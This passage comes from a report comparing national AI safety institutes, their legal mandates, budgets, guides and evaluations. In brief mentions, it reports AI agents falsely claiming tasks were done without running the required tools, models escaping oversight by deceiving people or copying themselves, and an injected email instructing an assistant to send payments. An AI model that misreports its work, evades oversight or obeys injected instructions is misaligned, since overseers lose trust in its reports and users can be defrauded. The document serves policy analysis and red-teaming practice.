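The government created the institute before legislating for it. The Ministry of Science and ICT presented its plan to a government committee in October 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, under its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo (김명주). The Korea Times (2024) reported that the ministry described it as a follow-up to the AI summit in Seoul that May. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research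 Institute (ETRI), a research body under the ministry. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement to work with the institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

The National Assembly passed the Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute operated for almost 14 months with only a policy mandate.

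### What Article 12 provides

*보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식* (김, 2025), a slide deck by the institute's director, quotes the act's article on the institute. Under the first paragraph, the science minister "may operate" (운영할 수 있다) an AI safety institute, so the law permits the government to run one but does not require it. Under the second, the institute "carries out" the listed work. The minister therefore cannot remove a function from the list while keeping the institute, but could apparently close the institute without a new act. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to entrust enforcement to its AI Office.

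The English translation of the Act by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows that Article 12 still covers the institute after an amendment of 20 January 2026. The slides list six functions:

1. **Defining and analysing risks.** Staff decide which dangers need attention at national level. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.
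2. **Research on safety policy.** Staff study the rules of other countries and international bodies and help the government write its own.
3. **Research on how to evaluate safety.** This means working out what to measure and how, and building the datasets and tools for it.
4. **Research on safety technology and standardisation.** The institute looks for ways to reduce risks and contributes to common specifications.
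5. **International exchange and cooperation.** The institute represents South Korea in the international network and in dealings with other institutes.
6. **Support for the safety of AI systems under Article 32.** Article 32 sets the duties for developers of the largest models, described below.

None of these functions is model testing itself. The third covers criteria and methods, but the institute still treats testing as part of its job. The list also doesn't include a right to access models, so the institute depends on developers' consent or on models with public weights. It omits content authentication because the Act makes labelling AI-generated content a separate duty for companies.

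The Act defines AI safety broadly, as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from AI-related risks and society has grounds to trust AI. 김 sorts the risks into faulty AI, misuse of AI and wider effects on society. Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* includes plans to assess AI's effects on the economy and employment, which would now be hard to fit into the security remit of Britain's institute.

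The plans also include safety consulting for Korean companies. This is consistent with the Act, whose purposes include "strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). 김 also calls the institute the "AI Sherpa Institute", presenting it as a guide for companies. A tester that also advises a company may learn more about its systems, but it has a reason to judge leniently the products it helped improve.

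### Duties for the largest models

Article 32 applies to what the ministry calls high-performance AI. Its operators may have to carry out a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report on what they have done, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Under a draft ministry notice summarised by Baker Botts, another law firm, a company would identify, assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, and submit the results.

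A system meets the compute threshold if its training used a total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The threshold is in the decree that implements the Act, so the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly describes the threshold as operations per second, which is a measure of computer speed.

The 400-billion-parameter model from the section on the EU shows how far the two thresholds differ. Its training used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations:

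- EU: (3.6 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 3.6, so the model is presumed to have systemic risk.
- South Korea: (3.6 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁶ = 0.36, so the safety duties do not apply.

By the same estimate, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion before it reached the Korean threshold.

Crossing the compute threshold may not be enough to trigger the duties. Cooley mentions only the compute figure, but Digital Today reports that a system must meet the other criteria as well. The draft notice also contained risk-based criteria for frontier systems. If every criterion is necessary, a model trained with less compute is exempt, however dangerous its abilities. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below its threshold. A smaller Korean model could still face separate duties if a company used it in a sensitive field such as health care or lending,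 because those duties depend on how a system is used.

According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry said in September 2025 that no model in South Korea or abroad yet met the 10²⁶ standard, though it expected some to do so soon. On that account, the duties it was drafting did not yet apply to anyone. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had begun in August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. This makes it hard to accept South Korean officials' description of the Act as a world first for frontier AI safety, reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

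### The ministry enforces, the institute supports

The institute can help a company work out how to test a system or reduce a risk, but the ministry decides whether the company has broken the law.

| Matter | Institute | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the largest models | Researches risks and evaluation methods | Drafts the threshold and the detailed requirements |
| A company's safety measures | Supports companies in meeting Article 32 | Checks compliance |
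| A suspected breach | No power to investigate | Can investigate under Article 40 and order correction |
| Penalties | None | Can impose administrative fines under Article 43 |

This division is incomplete because the science minister is responsible for AI policy, for enforcing the Act and for operating the institute, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. A developer that shows the institute a weakness is therefore showing it to a body under the minister who could order an investigation. The list of the institute's six functions does not specify whether it may pass on what it learns. A written rule would probably encourage companies to be more open with the testers.

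Digital Today reported that the ministry has promised companies a grace period of at least a year, which runs until January 2027 at the earliest. Before the Act took effect, officials spoke of "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

Because most developers of very large models are foreign, the Act can also apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. It requires foreign AI companies operating in South Korea to name a local representative to deal with the government. The ministry can question and eventually fine this representative, but the requirement does not give the institute access to unreleased models.

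### Forty-two models and six evaluators

For its first published evaluation, the institute used its own tools to test a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. The institute worked with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body.

In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the subjects of the tests but gave no results. In the ZDNet Korea article *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, 이 (2026) wrote that this caution had led some people to question what the institute was achieving. People in the industry suspected that it was reluctant to expose the gap between the leading foreign models and those from the ministry's own Korean foundation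 model programme. If they are right, the institute has a conflict of interest that the Act does not resolve, because a poor result for a Korean model would embarrass the ministry that oversees it.

On 15 June, the institute released its first report with detailed figures. The report covers a joint test with Singapore's institute of whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary, harmless instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks often handled data unsafely, and some reported that a job was finished when they had not run the required tools. Checking only whether agents completed their tasks would therefore miss the unsafe data handling, and relying on their own reports would miss the skipped tools. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so buyers cannot tell which to avoid.

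Kim Myuhng-joo has since promised to publish as much as possible about future evaluations unless the company refuses, and has warned that some models may stay anonymous at a company's request. This is better than a bare list, but it lets the companies with the most to hide veto publication. The case for a veto is particularly weak for models with public weights, which the institute can run without the developer's help.

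The ministry and the institute then signed agreements with the leading American developers. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April and one with Anthropic on 18 June. The institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June, extending the ministry's October 2025 partnership with the company to safety (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). OpenAI and the institute plan to exchange evaluation methods and use the institute's Korean-language benchmarks to test jointly for false answers and safety problems. The work with Anthropic is to include attacks on autonomous agents to find their weaknesses, tests for misuse in Korean, and information sharing on cyber threats. 이's account of the agreements mentions no promise of access to models before release.

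The institute can help these companies most by testing in Korean. The network's joint exercises showed that safeguards can weaken outside English, and a Korean tester is more likely than a developer in California to notice when a refusal in Korean still contains the dangerous instructions.

The institute also gives practical advice. In February it held a three-day workshop on AI security, funded by the US State Department, with the American research organisations RAND and MITRE. About 60 people from 17 companies and four other bodies attended the first day. According to ZDNet Korea's *"AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"…AI안전연구소, 미국 랜드·마이터와 전략 공조*, one example of a security risk was an email containing an instruction to send payments to a certain address, which an AI assistant might follow when it next looked through the inbox. On the second day, companies could review their own systems with the American specialists.

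In October the institute held its first joint technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that about 30 people took part and that the Korean side presented its work on test attacks on models that handle images or sound as well as text. That month 정 (2026), who visited the institute for the newspaper ETNews, described tests of Korean and foreign models for cyber risks, national security risks and agents acting on their own.

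In September, 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reported that the institute had six staff carrying out technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. Its budget and computing power were also far below those of the British, American and Japanese institutes. Any difference in how the three countries count evaluators could hardly explain a staffing gap this large.

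The list covers 42 models in 16 months, or between two and three a month. Partners share some of the work, and a standard set of questions takes little time to run. But six people could not run each model repeatedly on a cyber range and read the transcripts for cheating. The list is therefore better evidence that the institute has examined many models than that it has examined any of them thoroughly.

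### Too blunt or too weak?

Industry groups have mostly objected to the rules for companies rather than to the institute. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, criticised the draft decree's transparency duties, impact assessments and procedure for deciding which systems count as high-impact, and wanted more precise definitions. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, called the compute threshold blunt and argued that the Act burdens firms with reports on their procedures when it should look at how their systems perform.

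In the September 2025 draft that both groups criticised, the ministry had already tried to keep the burden light by setting a high threshold and planning a period of guidance before fines. It had also said it would use existing laws on administrative investigations and public complaints to decide when there was enough evidence to investigate a company, which should reduce the risk of abuse.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, as ITIF argues. But so few systems reach 10²⁶ operations that the rule burdens hardly anyone, and its main fault is more likely that it leaves out dangerous models. Judging systems by performance would address both problems, but the government would have to measure that performance, and the ministry cannot expect six evaluators to do so for every large model on the Korean market.

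Calls to amend the Act began before it took effect. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a growing view that public debate on changes should start at once, because legislators had written the Act before they fully understood how fast the technology would develop. The ministry set up a group of more than 40 experts to propose improvements. It has one subcommittee for academics and lawyers, one for civil society, and one for industry, which includes companies that want lighter duties. The group was to identify problems in the first half of 2026 and work out remedies in the second.

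## The institutes of Japan and Singapore

The institutes of Japan and Singapore also have no power over companies, and both put much of their effort into helping companies test their own AI. Many of these companies build products, such as chatbots that answer employees' questions from company documents, on models that someone else trained.

### Japan's institute and its ministries

Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. The opening followed the Hiroshima AI Process, in which Japan led work on international principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The institute's secretariat is part of IPA, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. IPA's English name was Information-technology Promotion Agency when the institute opened and is now Innovation Platform Agency.

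Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, along with IPA and four national research organisations. The Cabinet Office leads a council of these members, which reviews government policy on AI safety and receives the institute's plans and results (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). A steering committee under the institute's director oversees its projects. In its 2025 status report, the Japan AI Safety Institute contrasted this arrangement with Britain's, where the government had put policy and technical decisions on AI safety in one ministry. The Japanese council includes the National Security Secretariat and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture. This range of members helps the institute reach many industries but gives its staff no obvious order of priorities.

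The institute has three roles: supporting the government by studying AI safety, examining ways to evaluate it and creating standards; serving as a hub for Japanese industry and universities; and working towards international agreement. In January 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) listed more specific tasks, including surveys of standards, checking tools and technology against disinformation, and plans for a testbed. It has described itself as "not an R&D organization", and relies on the research bodies for joint studies.

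The institute takes a broad view of safety that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as physical harm and protection from attackers. On risks to society, it cites the British institute's 2023 founding paper, whose priorities British ministers have since narrowed.

The director of Japan's institute, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo Holdings. She therefore knows what a large company needs from the institute's guidance, but the institute would need clear conflict-of-interest rules if it assessed products that insurers sell or use.

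Japan's institute traces its role to the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, which designated it the country's central institution for AI safety. This is a policy mandate, set out in a strategy that the government writes anew every year. Japan passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, but the institute's July 2026 overview lists the act only as a date on a timeline and does not cite it as a source of authority.

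### What companies should check

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) sets out ten perspectives from which a company should examine a system built on a large language model. The institute drew them from Japan's AI guidelines for business and from American, British and Singaporean publications. It added an eleventh, for agents, in July 2026. Each perspective comes with a list of example checks, and the table gives one example for each perspective.

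| Perspective | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | Does the system withhold information useful for terrorism, cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Can users tell that an AI system produced the answer? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does the answer stay the same when only a person's sex or nationality changes, where neither should matter? |
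| High-risk and unintended use | Does the system avoid harmful answers when someone uses it for a purpose the company did not plan? |
| Privacy protection | Can someone identify a person by combining several harmless answers? |
| Security | Do defences stop instructions that would make connected systems do something unintended? |
| Explainability | Does the system show the sources or reasoning behind its answer, where it has that function? |
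| Robustness | Do questions with similar meanings get consistent answers? |
| Data quality | Can the company trace where its data came from? |
| Verifiability | Are there logs and technical records that would help explain a failure? |
| Observation and control | Can staff detect an agent drifting from its goal, and stop it? |

A company tests the training data first, then the model, and then the complete system, including the databases and outside services connected to it. Developers normally do the early checks, and the companies that build the model into a product do the later ones. The institute expects companies to do most of the testing themselves but recommends using experts who did not work on the product. It also wants companies to repeat the tests once people are using the system, since a change to a connected service can affect the system's answers.

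The institute added the perspective for agents because designers cannot foresee everything an agent will do. A company should limit an agent's permissions in advance, monitor what it does, and keep a way for a person to intervene. The company should also test whether a person can intervene in realistic conditions, not just confirm that the design includes a stop button.

Storing an agent's chain of thought could help investigators, but the institute acknowledges an argument that companies should not collect or keep these records, for safety reasons. It suggests encrypting them and opening them only when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable compromise for investigating accidents, but it would not help staff detect an agent's misbehavior as it happens.

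### One check, worked through

Suppose a company gives its employees a chatbot that searches internal documents, some containing home addresses. Under the privacy perspective, the company should check whether the chatbot controls the release of personal information when it finds such a document.

A tester could ask for a colleague's address directly, then rephrase the request or split it across several questions. The tester would also need to use an account that should not have access to the document. If the chatbot refuses but the search tool still returns the file, the permissions are wrong even though the answer looks safe.

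Testers need to repeat requests because the same request can produce different answers. If a request reveals the address 5% of the time, and attempts are independent, a tester who makes 20 attempts would miss the leak about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In its guidance on red teaming, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises companies to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and how many times to try it, but does not set a number. It also warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise failed.

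The company must also decide how much leakage is too much. For several perspectives, the Japan AI Safety Institute tells companies to measure a score and confirm that it presents no problem, but does not give a pass mark. Each organisation defines the level it requires, according to its system and data. A single pass mark would make little sense, because a hospital and a restaurant chain should have different privacy standards. But two hospitals could both follow the guide and accept very different risks, and patients would have no way to know.

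### Fifteen steps for an attack

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes how to carry out such checks as an organised attack. The institute first published it in September 2024. It then red-teamed a system that retrieves documents before answering, and used that experience to make the guide more practical in March 2025.

The first five steps are preparation. Managers approve the exercise, form a red team and find the money and staff, bringing in outside attackers if the company lacks the skills. The team then plans the work, prepares accounts and access, and agrees whom to call if something breaks. It also warns other departments, since the attacks may set off alarms. The team should report any critical weakness at once rather than wait for the final report.

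Steps 6 to 10 cover the attack itself. For the document chatbot, the team would trace how information moves between the files, the search tool and the model, and identify what needs protection. It would then write risk scenarios, such as an employee obtaining a colleague's address, and choose those that are likely to succeed and would have serious consequences. Next, it would design specific attacks, carry them out and keep records. Finally, it would delete its temporary accounts and restore any defences it had relaxed.

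In the last five steps, the team analyses the results and has colleagues check its report for factual errors. The managers responsible for the system write a final report and a plan that puts the most urgent repairs first. They then follow up on the repairs, attacking the system again if necessary.

Separating attackers from managers is useful because the people who built the chatbot are not the only ones judging it. But the managers who receive the findings also decide what to repair, and none of the 15 steps requires them to tell customers or the institute. A company could therefore complete the process, discover a serious leak and keep selling the product.

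For companies that buy their models from others, the advice to test the complete system is probably the most valuable. The institute points out that even a well-tested model does not make the surrounding product secure. Neither a frontier developer nor a government institute can test a chatbot against personnel files it has never seen.

### Japan's work in 2026

Japan's institute has also been working on tools for these tests. In October 2025 it set up a task force of companies, including NTT and SB Intuitions, on its environment for running safety evaluations. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026), the task force wanted to avoid two outcomes: unsafe AI that harms its users and its maker's reputation, and safe AI that is so inconvenient or expensive that nobody wants it. The companies spent the first year identifying problems with the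 environment and considering new functions for later years. They know which tests are practical, but they have a commercial interest in keeping the tests undemanding.

A project called JAI-Trust is building Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI. *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会の取り組み（エージェント）* (大塚, 築地 and 長谷川, 2026) describes work up to May 2026, in which specialists translated foreign test questions into Japanese and refined the translations. The group then compared real models' answers in the two languages. It treats this work as preparation for original Japanese datasets on agents. Those datasets will matter because translated tests may miss dangers that their foreign writers did not consider, though they can show that a safeguard is weaker in Japanese.

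The institute has a separate working group, whose members come mostly from the private sector, with subgroups on health care, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). They collect practical cases and turn them into guidance for particular fields. This could make up for the vagueness of the general guides, since medical experts can better judge how much error is acceptable in a medical chatbot.

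### How a university centre became Singapore's institute

Singapore's AI safety institute is an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates communications and media, designated it as the institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

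The government had announced the centre two years earlier to develop "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing private information. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported that the centre would also train local specialists and help businesses in the field. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, the government's funding announcement already mentioned technologies for verifying and explaining how AI systems perform.

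IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the Digital Trust Centre S$50 million over five years, according to The Edge Markets. That is about S$10 million a year for the whole centre, so the amount available for AI safety is probably smaller. The centre dates the grant from 1 October 2022. If the five years began then, the money will run out in autumn 2027 and the institute will need a new funding decision.

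According to its *About Us* page, the Singapore AI Safety Institute is responsible for leading the country's AI evaluation and testing and for helping to fill gaps in the science of AI safety. It also develops policy, brings together local researchers and works with foreign institutes. Its tasks include content assurance, which concerns the origin of AI-generated material.

Three bodies share responsibility for guidance and tools. The university centre supplies research. IMDA partners with the centre and publishes guidance under its own name, including a governance framework for AI agents. The AI Verify Foundation develops tools such as Project Moonshot, open-source software that helps companies do red teaming. AI Verify itself began in 2022 as a testing framework and toolkit that companies could use to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner".

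Placing the institute in a university gives the testers some independence from the regulator, but not much, because IMDA chose the centre, helps pay for it and shares its work. A company that holds an IMDA licence might reasonably ask whether the regulator will see what the company shows the testers.

The fullest account of Singapore's testing comes from the joint exercise on agents described earlier, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Neither of the two models that Seah and colleagues tested passed half of its tasks on average. Some of those tasks were harmless requests, so the results are a warning to any company planning to let an agent handle payments or customer records. But a company could not use the results to choose between the models, because the institutes did not disclose which model got which score.

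### The two compared

The five questions from the opening section show that the institutes differ more in where they sit than in what they can do.

| Question | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the mandate? | The government, in an annual strategy | IMDA, by designation |
| Which risks does it cover? | A broad range, from bias and privacy to weapons information and agents | AI safety in general, with an emphasis on testing; content assurance |
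| How does it get access to models? | No right of access among its stated roles; companies test their own systems | No right of access in its stated mission; joint tests have used models with public weights |
| What must follow a finding? | Nothing in law; the guides recommend a repair plan | Nothing in its stated mission |
| What must it publish? | No stated duty, though it issues a yearly status report | No stated duty, though joint tests have produced public reports |

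The two countries' guidance also overlaps. Japan's institute refers companies to IMDA's framework for agents and studied Project Moonshot when writing its red-teaming guide. A company operating in both countries should be able to reuse much of its testing, although neither institute promises to accept the other's results.

### Why would a company follow the advice?

A company may follow voluntary guidance because a failure would be expensive. Leaked customer records, for example, damage its reputation whether or not the law required a test. This motive is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when nobody can trace it to the product.

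Buyers can put more pressure on suppliers. Japan's institute suggests that companies consult its red-teaming guide when they procure AI systems. A hospital, for instance, could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the contract obliged the supplier to provide a recent red-teaming report and proof of repairs. The 12 ministries and agencies on Japan's council could do the same, and their contracts would probably reach more suppliers than a hospital's. Buyers would still have to specify the level of safety they wanted, because the guide doesn't set one.

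Industry regulators could go further by adding the checks to their own rules. Japan is well placed for this because the health and transport ministries sit on the council, and the institute already has a subgroup on health care. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks and insurers, has no separate seat, but it belongs to the Cabinet Office, which leads the council. In Singapore, IMDA could use its powers over communications and media companies, but other regulators oversee banks and hospitals.

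Companies that sell abroad have another reason to follow the advice of Japan's institute. The institute refers companies to the EU's AI Act for examples of high-risk uses, and it has published a comparison of Japanese and American guidance. An exporter that follows the advice can therefore prepare some of its evidence for foreign customers and regulators at the same time. However, following a Japanese guide does not satisfy European law, and a company that sells only in Japan gains nothing from the comparison.

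These pressures all work better if someone other than the seller can check the tests. Japan's institute expects independent evaluation of AI to develop as auditing did in accounting, and notes that some Japanese firms already offer it. But financial auditors work to common standards. Without a required level to test against, an AI evaluator could only report whether a company had met the level it set for itself.

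## Institutes built on existing bodies in Canada, France, India, Australia and China

Singapore turned an existing research centre into its institute. Canada, France and India built theirs on a larger scale by linking or funding existing laboratories, universities and agencies. Australia set up a new branch of a ministry, but outside research bodies do part of its technical work. In China, a group of research organisations formed an association. A small office or committee usually coordinates the work, while many of the researchers remain employed by other organisations.

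The four governments created their institutes through budgets, strategies and announcements, so the institutes all have policy mandates.

### Canada

Canada's government set aside C$50 million for an institute in its April 2024 budget, and the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched it on 12 November, according to Tech Policy Press' *Initial takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute launch*. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes the money as an initial budget for five years. The institute goes by CAISI, as the American centre did until autumn 2026, but the two are unrelated.

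Canada's institute is part of the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, where a dedicated office coordinates policy and deals with other countries. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes two streams of research, both carried out outside this office. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran the national AI strategy, manages research on questions the investigators choose. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects the government chooses, including joint work with other countries.

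CIFAR receives its money under a contribution agreement, while the National Research Council works under a memorandum of understanding with the department. CIFAR is to receive C$27 million. If that comes out of the original C$50 million, more than half the money goes to work whose research questions ministers do not set, and C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, is left for the office and the government's own projects.

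According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), CIFAR's programme took its first priorities from the international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, and is guided by a research council with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes. Bengio founded one of those institutes, Mila in Montreal.

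The Canadian AI Safety Institute's broad remit covers impersonation and fraud with synthetic content, as well as systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. CIFAR's researchers also work on privacy and on the safe use of AI where mistakes would have serious consequences. A new way to measure deception in small models would be useful research within this remit, but it may not help a minister who needs to know next week whether a particular new model is dangerous. The government-directed stream is better suited to that request.

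When the Canadian institute launched, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, contrasted this design with the British and American institutes, which governments had set up partly to test developers' models. Tech Policy Press asked whether the Canadian institute would prioritize the most serious risks from the next generation of systems. Its remit allows this, but investigators lead so much of the research that its priorities depend largely on which projects people propose.

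Canada has nonetheless tested models with other countries. In the international network's exercise on agents, Canadian testers produced the Farsi result and corrected a misleading score. They used models that were already available, which shows that a modest institute can contribute without early access.

### France

The French government announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA in French) on 31 January 2025, Indiplomacy reported. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, presented it shortly before the AI summit in Paris. INESIA is a federation whose members the government brought together without creating a new legal structure, according to Campus France.

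| Member | What it is | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The national cybersecurity agency | Knowledge of attacks and of how to protect systems |
| Inria | The national research institute for computer science | Researchers who can develop new methods |
| LNE | The national laboratory for measurement and testing | Experience of designing and running evaluations |
| PEReN | A government unit of digital specialists | Technical help for regulators |

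The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise lead the federation. The first works under the prime minister and coordinates security policy across government. The second is the part of the economy ministry that supports French business. France 2030, a state investment programme, also supports the institute (LNE, 2025).

INESIA's work includes evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, analysing risks to national security and supporting the regulation of AI. Its members are well suited to these tasks. LNE, for instance, had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years. It had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems, experience that a new institute would need years to build.

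However, most of it came from narrower systems than today's frontier models. A laboratory can know how to measure a translation system's errors precisely and still not know what counts as dangerous help with a biological weapon. The security secretariat can bring in people with that knowledge, and ANSSI already has experts on cyber-attacks. The difficulty is organisational, since the person who designs a test and the person who can recognise a dangerous answer may work for different bodies with different secrecy rules.

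The enterprise directorate wants French AI companies to succeed, so it might prefer to interpret a bad result for one of them leniently. The security secretariat has less reason to. Putting both in charge may produce a better balance than either would alone, or it may keep awkward findings from being published until both agree.

INESIA took part in the network's July 2025 exercise on agents. Its advice to start by identifying the decision a test will inform is particularly sensible for a federation, whose members would otherwise tend to run the tests they already know. INESIA has no authority over developers.

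### India

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme the government launched in March 2024 to expand the country's AI industry and spread its benefits. One part of the mission, called Safe and Trusted AI, funds work on risks.

IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design. The mission runs the hub, and universities, research bodies and companies join and take on projects. The institute can therefore start a new line of work by finding a partner who already knows the subject. At the same event, ministers announced that more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, would be available through approved suppliers. This capacity was for the whole mission, not just the institute.

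The government called its method a "techno-legal approach", which in practice means building tools that help people meet legal and ethical requirements. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, listed eight projects already under way. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, concerns machine unlearning, which means removing particular data's influence from a model after training. For example, a hospital that wrongly included a patient's records in its training data could use unlearning to remove their effect without retraining the whole model.

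IndiaAI wants the institute to do "indigenous research" on governance and find approaches to safety that suit the developing world, which is quite different from testing whether a frontier model can attack a network. A model that works well in English but gives bad medical advice in an Indian language could do great harm in India without coming near any threshold for catastrophic risk, and a foreign institute would be unlikely to look for the problem.

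IndiaAI has also issued a call for partners to join the institute, whose design depends on outside organisations coming forward. Such a call helps the hub find out who is working on a problem, but the institute's agenda may then follow the interests of those who apply.

The AI governance guidelines that the electronics ministry published in November 2025 define the institute's role more clearly. They propose a group of senior officials to coordinate AI policy, a committee of experts to advise that group, and the safety institute to supply technical knowledge. The institute would study risks, develop tests, draft standards and work with its foreign counterparts. Existing regulators would continue to enforce the law in their own fields. Because the guidelines are not binding, they do not guarantee the institute a budget or give it the right to examine models.

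The institute's progress is hard to judge from official descriptions. In March 2026, fourteen months in, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described it as working to build trust among its partners and developing tools and frameworks. That is not long for research, but a government seeking independent advice on a model released that spring would have needed more finished work.

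### Australia

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit and a week before the National AI Plan, in which the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* recounts that an earlier minister had spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which the government then dropped. Instead, the institute would help existing regulators keep up with AI.

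Papers released under freedom of information show how officials designed it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) includes a February 2026 briefing for Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology. It sets out a branch of the department with four teams:

- one watches for new capabilities, emerging risks and harms that have already occurred;
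- one tests advanced systems and does research on safety;
- one advises agencies and regulators and deals with outside experts and the intelligence services;
- one handles requests from the rest of government and tracks what regulators do about each risk.

The last team's work is unusual because most institutes report a finding and leave the rest to others. In the Australian design, this team is supposed to notice if the medicines regulator, for example, receives a warning about AI in medical devices and does nothing. The branch can't order the regulator to act, but it can tell ministers that nobody is responsible for a risk.

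Officials said that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body", has no statutory powers and doesn't advise the public. The National AI Centre, another government body, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses. This role is narrower than the one announced three months earlier in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, where Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised that the institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The two statements are compatible if the institute supplies evidence and regulators enforce the law, but a reader of the announcement could easily have expected the institute to do more.

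Ayres, the industry minister, put the institute's budget at A$29.9 million. The department's briefing lists A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year. Either figure averages about A$7.5 million a year over the first four years, well under a tenth of the British institute's budget. The critics in IDM argue that this cannot pay for everything ministers expect, given the cost of testing advanced AI.

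#### The first months

The department planned to have its own testing capability for frontier AI by the end of April 2026. Charlton said in a July speech, *AI Safety Forum*, that the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. He did not name the models or report any results, so it is difficult to tell how much of the testing the institute did itself.

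Kate Conroy leads the Australian AI Safety Institute, whose staff include people who have worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. The institute lists CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, among its technical partners. It is studying how people can supervise AI systems more capable than today's, in partnership with CSIRO and British partners. It is also developing a framework for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, together with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation.

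Charlton compared those risks to city traffic, where a jam can form even when every driver obeys the rules. For example, one company's purchasing agent might accept a false claim from a supplier's agent and pass it to a third company's accounting agent. Each agent might be working as its owner intended, and testing any one alone would miss the problem. These risks are a good subject for a small institute because studying them doesn't require early access to the newest model.

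In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. The agreement with the British institute provides for shared findings on frontier AI capabilities, joint research and possible staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian government also has a memorandum with Anthropic, under which the company is to work with the Australian institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

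#### From adviser to examiner

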